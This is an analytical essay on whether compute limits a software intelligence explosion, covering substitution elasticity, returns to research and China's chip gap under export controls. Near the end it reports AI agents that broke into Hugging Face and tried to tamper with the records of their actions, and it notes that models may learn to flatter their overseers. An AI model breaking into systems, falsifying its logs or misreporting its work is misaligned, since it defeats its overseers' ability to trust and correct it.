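Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, K is experimental compute, L is the amount of thinking and a is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ is easier to interpret as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, researchers who are short of chips can largely compensate by thinking harder, such as by designing better experiments or learning more from small ones. If σ is below 1, more thinking without more experiments soon adds almost nothing, just as extra bakers add little bread when the bakery has one oven.

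Suppose AI increases thinking a hundredfold while compute stays fixed, and the two have equal weight (a = 0.5). Both inputs start at 1, so output does too. If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5 and

Y = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100^0.5)² = 5.5² ≈ 30

If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and

Y = 1/(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 2

As σ approaches 0, output doesn't rise at all. The same formula gives these results for other increases in thinking:

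| σ | 2 times the thinking | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 6 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A hundredfold increase is small compared with others discussed in this debate. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model writes about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, once a model matches an expert and costs no more to run than today's. If σ is 0.5, this workforce would only double the company's research output.

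Small changes in σ matter a great deal when σ is below 1. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought considers a case where ρ = −0.2, which makes σ 0.83. In that case, an unlimited supply of AI researchers, however capable, would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. A 30-fold speed-up would still feel like an explosion to anyone living through it.

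This debate holds compute fixed, but a government buying chips increases it. Once AI can do the thinking, both the thinking and the experiments run on chips. A buyer with a hundred times as many chips can then do a hundred times as much of each, and the formula gives a hundred times the output for any value of σ. A low σ would rule out most software intelligence explosions, but it would make chips more valuable to a state, because nothing else could replace them.

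### Two estimates of σ from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from what AI companies buy. A company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. The size of this response reveals σ:

K/L = constant × (wage/price of compute)^σ

If wages double relative to the price of compute and σ is 1, compute per employee doubles. If σ is near zero, compute per employee hardly changes, because the company needs compute and employees in fixed proportions.

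The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from a business database, wages from company accounts and job advertisements, and compute prices from what cloud providers charge for chips. Their baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers are good substitutes. The price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and companies responded by buying far more compute per employee.

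But an experiment may have to be nearly as large as the models it is meant to improve. GPT-4 took about 64 times as much compute as GPT-3, so a laboratory that also increased its experimental compute 64-fold could run only as many near-frontier experiments as before. Whitfill and Wu's alternative version therefore replaces K with the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could afford, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. Training runs grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies didn't replace experiments with people, so σ came out at −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

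The choice between these versions matters much more than the statistical error. Even with generous allowance for bad data, the baseline estimate of σ stays above 1 and the alternative stays below 1. More efficient algorithms don't remove the problem, because they reduce the compute needed to train the frontier model and to run the experiments by the same proportion. If σ is below 1, a software intelligence explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

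Neither version is convincing. The baseline uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. The alternative relies on the weak assumption that research compute was always a third of training compute. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu based this ratio on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every company and year, although the study is supposed to measure how that number responds to prices.

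The true ratio of experiment compute to training compute may be very different. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. Using the wrong ratio would not distort the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu are among the co-authors of this later paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

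### Whether experiments must grow with frontier models

The best evidence that experiments must get larger comes from work by Gundlach and colleagues, summarised in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). They retrained older kinds of model with and without individual innovations and extrapolated the results to frontier scale. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and all other changes contributed a factor of about 2.6. A laboratory limited to small experiments would have seen little of the benefit and might have dropped some of the best ideas.

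Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) gives the transformer as an example of a method whose advantage grows with scale, and describes such methods as a problem for automated researchers with small experiment budgets. But the transformer's advantage also showed up in a test that used little compute. A small experiment can show that a method is better without showing how much better it will become at scale. The harder cases are methods whose ranking reverses as they are scaled up, which Khatri and colleagues found in reinforcement learning.

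Researchers may also have found methods that suit large models because they were building ever larger ones, a possibility raised by Cunningham and colleagues. If compute stopped growing, people and AI systems would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed scale, and nobody knows how many exist.

Small experiments have been enough for many ideas, including about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue that have hardware estimates. Scaling laws also let developers predict the results of large runs from much smaller ones, and AI might learn to do this better. The truth probably lies between Whitfill and Wu's two versions, with experiments growing, but more slowly than frontier models. σ would then vary with the kind of research. An AI that speeds up arithmetic on chips can check its work in minutes, while one that redesigns pretraining may need thousands of chips to test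 its changes.

### Returns to research effort

Even with unlimited experiments, progress could slow because researchers find the easy ideas first. Economists describe this with the returns to research effort, r, where doubling total research effort multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^r. Once AI does all the research, better software also provides more researchers. If r is above 1, each doubling of total effort more than doubles software efficiency, so the next doubling takes less time and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if r is below 1, it gradually slows.

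Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r in three areas of AI, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9:

| Area | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | within the 1.2–1.9 range | 0.38–2.71 |

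With an r of 1.89, doubling research effort makes software 3.7 times as efficient. But the intervals for vision and reinforcement learning include values well below 1, and paper counts are a crude measure of research effort. A count of language papers, for example, omits the computer vision research that produced residual connections, which every transformer uses. Including more outside research could raise r, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than research in companies.

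Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's own inputs. From 2022 to 2025, the company's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending, these figures imply an r of about 0.96, just under the threshold.

The largest correction comes from fixed compute. In the intermediate case of σ = 1, a 1 percent rise in thinking raises research effort by only about a third of a percent, because thinking makes up about a third of the spending. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide every estimate of r by three, which lowers the range from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.63. AI would still speed up research when it began contributing, but the feedback loop would fade. An r above 1 is evidence for an explosion only if σ is also above 1, or if experimental compute hardly limits research.

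### The tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to work out how fast an explosion could be. They model the growth of software quality, A, as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01.

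After full automation, they assume that E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^0.39, because 1.40 − 1.01 = 0.39. Each time software quality doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress is then more than ten times as fast, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

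This result holds only if AI does all of the research, r stays at its historical level, and neither compute nor data limits progress. Chan and colleagues warn that past compute growth may have inflated estimates of r. They also list reasons the estimates could be too low, such as that they omit post-training, or that one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Training runs can last three months or more, which is hard to reconcile with an acceleration in which a doubling eventually takes two weeks.

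The result also depends on the length of the first doubling. A first doubling of 4.5 months matches the roughly sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Epoch AI's benchmark work suggests. With the nearly twofold yearly gain that Patel and Han measured in small pretraining experiments, the same nine doublings would take almost four years. If the calculation with 4.5 months continues past nine doublings, software quality becomes infinite before the end of the 19th month. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the formula breaks down at such extremes. Ho and Whitfill make the same objection, since even infinitely many excellent researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish. The calculation is best read as showing that a large acceleration is possible if nothing else limits progress.

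### What two models from autumn 2026 change

Chan and colleagues begin with fully automated research, which doesn't exist yet. Two other models estimate whether the feedback is already strong enough while people still do part of the work.

In the September version of their paper, Cunningham and colleagues derive a test for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI capabilities improve faster and faster without more people or chips. They reason that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index, and they assume that doubling research effort doubles efficiency. The acceleration therefore sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain is enough to double research effort again, which requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

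Cunningham and colleagues then estimated how much productivity has risen per point so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make programmers faster. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point. This is below the threshold, and they think the staff probably exaggerated.

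An average over 16 points could still obscure a recent increase. If the last eight points had produced the whole fourfold gain, each would have been worth 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to keep rising. Their result is decent evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration over the whole period from early 2025, but weak evidence about the end of 2026.

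Their model also allows for a limited acceleration. AI might become much better at tasks with clear scores, including parts of its own training, without becoming much better at other work in the economy. Progress could also come in spurts. If a training run spends half its compute on each of two processes, and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one of them, the whole run becomes about twice as efficient and then stops improving. But better models also earn more money to buy more chips, so a company could keep accelerating even if a software intelligence explosion is impossible.

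Tadepalli's model, published in October, measures AI research labour by separating capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks. He separates them because in Chan and colleagues' formula, a large enough number of weak researchers can replace any strong one, which he finds implausible. He gives the example of first-year computer science students replacing Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's early GPT models.

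An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do hold everything up. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks. With unlimited AI labour, the most that research output can rise is

1/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where α is the share of tasks AI can do. Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. If AI could do only the 26 percent of research work that Claude led at Anthropic in August, output could rise at most 2.2-fold. At 50 percent the limit is about sixfold, and at 90 percent it is more than 360-fold. Most of the possible acceleration therefore comes from automating the last tasks.

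Tadepalli estimates how fast α grows from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli's model assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length, and that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. This is the weakest step, because length isn't the only thing that makes research hard, as GPT-6's debugging failures show.

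Tadepalli expresses both results as returns, which, like r, must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. He estimates capability returns at 3.45 (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both exceeded 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain quantities. Tadepalli warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose from noisy historical data.

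Efficiency is the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli combines estimates of efficiency growth that range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite one of tenfold. Learning the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, and learning everything else would remove 24 percent. But the model leaves out experimental compute, so even knowing the exact rate would not answer the question on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ.

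### Kokotajlo and Erdil

In November, Patel recorded a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They agreed that they differed mainly over a software intelligence explosion, which Erdil described as a feedback loop on fixed compute that might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent.

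Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. After that, he expects progress to accelerate, probably by a lot, and the weaknesses of current models, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify so much confidence, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

The estimates support Erdil's side of the argument about evidence. Kokotajlo's forecast requires an early date for full automation, returns that stay above 1, and enough substitution between thinking and experiments, and the data are far from settling the last two. But weak evidence doesn't justify a very low probability either, and Erdil doesn't give one. Patel notes that Kokotajlo and Erdil both consider the gap between their numbers fairly small, and that even a 20 percent chance of AI more capable than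 any human expert before 2029 would call for a plan.

Measuring σ for research on frontier models, through an experiment inside an AI company, would settle most of this disagreement. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets, comparing how much they discover, and testing whether methods found in small runs work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of labour as well, and using AI agents instead of people to make the experiment cheaper.

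The easiest proposed test is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Their answers would probably not be precise enough to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute. With equal weights, doubling the thinking raises output by 46 percent if σ is 2 and by 33 percent if σ is 0.5, and no manager could reliably tell those apart. The gap is wider with ten times the thinking, which raises output 4.3-fold if σ is 2 and 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5. To test this, a company could give some teams ten times as many agents as others, keep their experimental compute the same, then try the best methods from each team in a much larger run.

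A high σ in such an experiment should move Erdil towards Kokotajlo, and a σ well below 1 should do the opposite. The experiment would not show when AI will be able to do all the research. Ho and Whitfill also point out that testing a method at frontier scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have. Those companies also hold most of the existing data on how research responds to compute, and Anthropic's redactions suggest they will be reluctant to publish it.

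## China and automated research: whether a country that is behind could catch up

A government whose researchers invent poorly has more to gain from automated research than one whose researchers invent well, because it could automate the part of the work that its own people do badly. China, the usual example, may not be weak at invention. It now leads the world in AI publications, share of citations and patent grants, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Those figures measure volume more than originality, and no Chinese model set a record on Epoch AI's capability index in the year to March 2026. But Chinese laboratories had far fewer chips, so the lack of records may be due more to hardware than to talent.

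If a state really is weaker at open-ended invention, though, whether automated researchers would make up for that weakness depends on what they need to work and who gets the best ones first.

### Why AI researchers might remove the handicap

AI systems that do research are easy to copy. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI does all AI research, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of human researchers in the United States took about seven decades to grow that much.

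Copies of an AI researcher also don't need free institutions. People with unlikely ideas often want to publish, argue with their superiors and change jobs, and a state that doesn't allow this may lose them to one that does. AI models can't emigrate, and a ministry could assign a thousand copies to ideas that every expert considers hopeless without putting any careers at risk. Japan's Fifth Generation project tied its engineers to one approach for ten years, and AI researchers would make it much cheaper to try other approaches too.

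A state that is behind could build automated researchers from open-weight models, which trail the best closed models by a few months. It could also distil a stronger model or steal its weights. China has the least need to steal, because its own companies make most of the best open-weight models.

Many past ideas needed little hardware. Barnett projects that the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, which is still modest by national standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a single Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, enough in theory to test about 80 such ideas at once.

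### What Chinese laboratories already do with AI

In March 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax said its new model, M2.7, had done 30 to 50 percent of the work in some research and development settings (CnTechPost, *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities*, 2026). MiniMax had used earlier versions of the model to build a research agent that manages data, training environments and tests (VentureBeat, *New MiniMax M2.7 proprietary AI model is self-evolving*).

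The figures from MiniMax and Anthropic don't establish which company had automated more research, even though MiniMax sounds far ahead. MiniMax chose the settings it reported on. Anthropic's figure, that Claude led about 1 percent of research work in early 2026, counts only work that needed no more than high-level human supervision.

SendTech Times' *China's AI Labs Turn Self-Improving Models Into A Chip-Efficiency Test* reports similar claims from Alibaba's Qwen team, ByteDance, Tsinghua University and researchers linked to Xiaomi, and finds the strongest evidence in narrow engineering tasks. One of these is writing kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a particular chip. Automating this work may help China more than the United States, because Huawei's chip software is much less mature than Nvidia's. An agent can also check a kernel in minutes, so even a laboratory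 with few chips can automate the work.

### A shortage of chips instead of inventors

Automated researchers and their experiments both need chips. A country that replaces human researchers with AI may therefore be short of computing power instead of inventors. Epoch AI has made several estimates of how large China's shortage of computing power is. The table gives chip counts in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same rated processing power.

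| | China | American counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the AI compute delivered since 2022 | about 10% | 72% |
| Share of AI compute owned at the end of 2025 | just over 5% | over 70%, held by five companies |
| Chips from the leading designer in 2026 | 880,000 (Huawei) | 23 million (Nvidia) |
| One large data centre | 81,000 (Horinger) | about 1.2 million (Colossus 2) |

The first row comes from customs records and includes chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In that row, the United States leads by about seven to one. The ownership figures, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), leave out chips that Chinese companies smuggled in or rented abroad. Smuggling explains much of the difference between 5 and 10 percent. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025,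 or 3 percent of the world's AI compute, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Huawei can't fill the gap soon. Its best chip of 2026 has about half the arithmetic performance of the four-year-old H100. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data, as the main limit on production. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory, and with Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

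A determined Chinese government could respond by concentrating the country's chips in one national project. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that leading American laboratories use only part of their country's chips. The smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total and were comparable to what xAI had at the end of 2025, so by that estimate a national project could have had about three times xAI's compute. The chips belong to competing companies and sit in many places, which would make one very large training run difficult. Research would be affected much less, because thousands of automated researchers and small experiments don't need to share a building. But taking the chips would leave Chinese companies unable to serve their customers, and the United States could concentrate its own chips too.

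Another reply is that the shortage may not last. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a post on LessWrong, argues that China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030. By then China might have mastered the most advanced chip-making machines, while American data centres ran short of electricity. Epoch AI also expects Chinese versions of those machines only after 2030. Whether that is too late depends on when AI takes over AI research. Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not to happen in 2027, in which case the race would begin while China was still short of chips. Erdil's median date is 2040, which would give China a decade or more to fix the shortage.

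### Export controls at the end of 2026

The size of the shortage also depends on decisions in Washington and Beijing. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It relaxed the restrictions slightly in January 2026. Officials began to judge each licence application for chips such as Nvidia's H200 separately instead of presuming they would refuse it, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

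*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that an American official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Part of China's shortage is its own choice, because its government wants companies to buy Chinese chips and restricts H200 imports through its own licences. It approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 H200s but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

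Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries. In November the Commerce Department moved to stop this with a rule intended to hinder them from using American chips "to train advanced SI models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). SI, short for "Super Intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. Suppliers now need a licence for any data centre that serves companies headquartered in China, above a threshold equal to roughly 750 H100s. Computing power below that threshold is enough for small experiments but not for training a frontier model. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

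Data centres with Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, so the full effect won't be clear before February 2027. Early signs suggest the controls have become harder to avoid. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and some data centres that had signed Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). Enforcement had clearly been poor until then, since *No Red Flags* estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China, almost nine times the power of Huawei's Horinger data centre.

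A different administration could reverse all this. If the United States exported three million H200s in a year, China would gain more computing power than it could make until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. No government could fix a shortage of original researchers that quickly. But more export licences wouldn't give China as many chips as the United States, because China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Without state money, they could afford far fewer chips even in an open market.

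### A leader with five times the chips and an eight-month lead

A simplified example shows how chips, models and the difficulty of finding ideas interact. Suppose the leader has five times the follower's compute, and the follower's models are eight months behind. AI does all the research in both countries. If methods improve sixfold a year, eight months of progress are worth a factor of

6^(8/12) ≈ 3.3

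Each of the leader's chips therefore does 3.3 times as much research work. The leader also has five times as many chips, so its AIs do 16.5 times as much thinking, but they have only five times as much compute for experiments.

Automation would narrow the gap in thinking only if the gap between the two countries' human researchers was wider than 16.5-fold. If the follower's researchers were half as productive as the leader's, automation would increase the follower's handicap from twofold to 16.5-fold. If they were a thirtieth as productive, it would reduce the handicap from 30-fold to 16.5-fold. Stealing the leader's model would reduce it to fivefold, the ratio of the two countries' chips, and stealing more software could not reduce it further.

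What happens next depends on σ, which measures how well thinking can replace experiments, and r, which measures how quickly good ideas run out. Let A be a country's software efficiency and S all the research it has done so far, in suitable units:

A = S^r

If σ is high, thinking sets the pace, and each month adds research in proportion to chips × A. If σ is near zero, experiments set the pace, and each month adds research in proportion to chips alone. Suppose the leader starts at today's sixfold yearly pace, neither country gets more chips, and neither copies the other. The leader's software, 3.3 times as efficient as the follower's at the start, is ahead by these factors after a year:

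| r | σ high | σ near zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 14 | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | 39 | 5.7 |

The follower gains ground in only one of the six cases, the one where experiments limit progress and ideas run out quickly, because the leader has already used up the easy ideas that the follower is still finding. With σ near zero, the gap tends towards 5^r in the long run, so the follower gains whenever r is below about 0.74. In the worst case for the follower, with σ high and r at 1.5, the leader's software becomes 15 times as efficient within the year, while the follower's becomes only 1.3 times as efficient.

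But followers do copy, which changes the result a great deal. If the follower always gets the leader's methods eight months late, its disadvantage depends on how much progress the leader makes in eight months. At today's pace, that is the same factor of 3.3. If r is below 1 and progress slows to half today's pace, the factor falls to 1.8. If r is above 1 and the pace doubles, it rises to 11. At the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues consider possible, an eight-month lag would equal more than six years of progress at today's pace.

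The example probably makes catching up look easier than it is. It treats a better model as equivalent to more researchers of the same ability, but a better model may also produce ideas that no number of weaker ones would. China's actual chip disadvantage is also closer to seven to one.

Copying also depends on what the leader reveals. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and Chan and colleagues warn that they could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. If the leader held back its best model for doing research, the delay before release would add to the follower's lag just when each month mattered most. But the leading companies have committed to spending enormous sums on chips and need paying customers, so they can't easily stop selling good models. Stolen weights and employees who change jobs would also limit secrecy.

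### Work that would still be scarce

If AI made competent research easy to produce, choosing what to research would matter more. Import AI (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude agents worked on the open problem of how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The agents proposed ideas, tested them and outperformed human researchers. They did much of what people call invention, but people had given them the problem. If MITI had had such agents in 1982, it might well have told them to make logic programs run faster, because logic programming was the focus of its Fifth Generation computer project.

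A state that dictates research priorities could therefore set millions of AI researchers to work on the wrong question, just as it could with human researchers. But democracies can make the same mistake, as Japan and the United States did in the 1980s. An authoritarian government could avoid it by setting aside a small share of its chips for unfashionable ideas, much as CIFAR did with its money, if its officials were willing to fund projects they didn't believe in.

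Judgement about which results matter, such as noticing that an odd one is important, might be harder to acquire, because people usually learn it by working near others who have it. The leading American companies have more of these people. If models develop the same judgement, countries that get the models will get the judgement too. If they don't, the country with the best human researchers will keep an advantage even after most of the work is automated.

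China could have an advantage in research that depends on physical experiments. Chan and colleagues expect fields such as biology to need feedback from the real world, which is slower and more expensive than a test on a computer. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), says that cheap open models are already spreading through Chinese factories, logistics networks and robots, where they generate real-world data. This data is unlikely to help much with improving language models, where the experiments are digital. It could matter a lot for transformative AI, which has to change the physical economy, and for the missing ideas about the physical world that LeCun is looking for.

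Honest reporting may be the most important scarce resource, because AI systems still misrepresent their work. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Managers need to find out quickly when a reported success is false. The argument that authoritarian states would be at a disadvantage is that officials who fear punishment pass good news upwards, and a model trained to satisfy those officials could learn to do the same.

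The Soviet bomb project shows that a dictatorship can get honest results when the test is whether a bomb explodes. AI has some comparable tests, since a proof either passes Lean or fails, and customers soon find out whether a model is any good. Free countries also produce flattering reports, such as Meta's advertised ranking for Llama 4. Outsiders can expose these more easily in the United States, where journalists and independent evaluators publish what they find, but Anthropic's redactions show that outsiders don't see everything. Political systems probably differ most in how they handle failures that only insiders can see. The surest way to catch those failures is to repeat the experiment, which a country short of chips can do less often.
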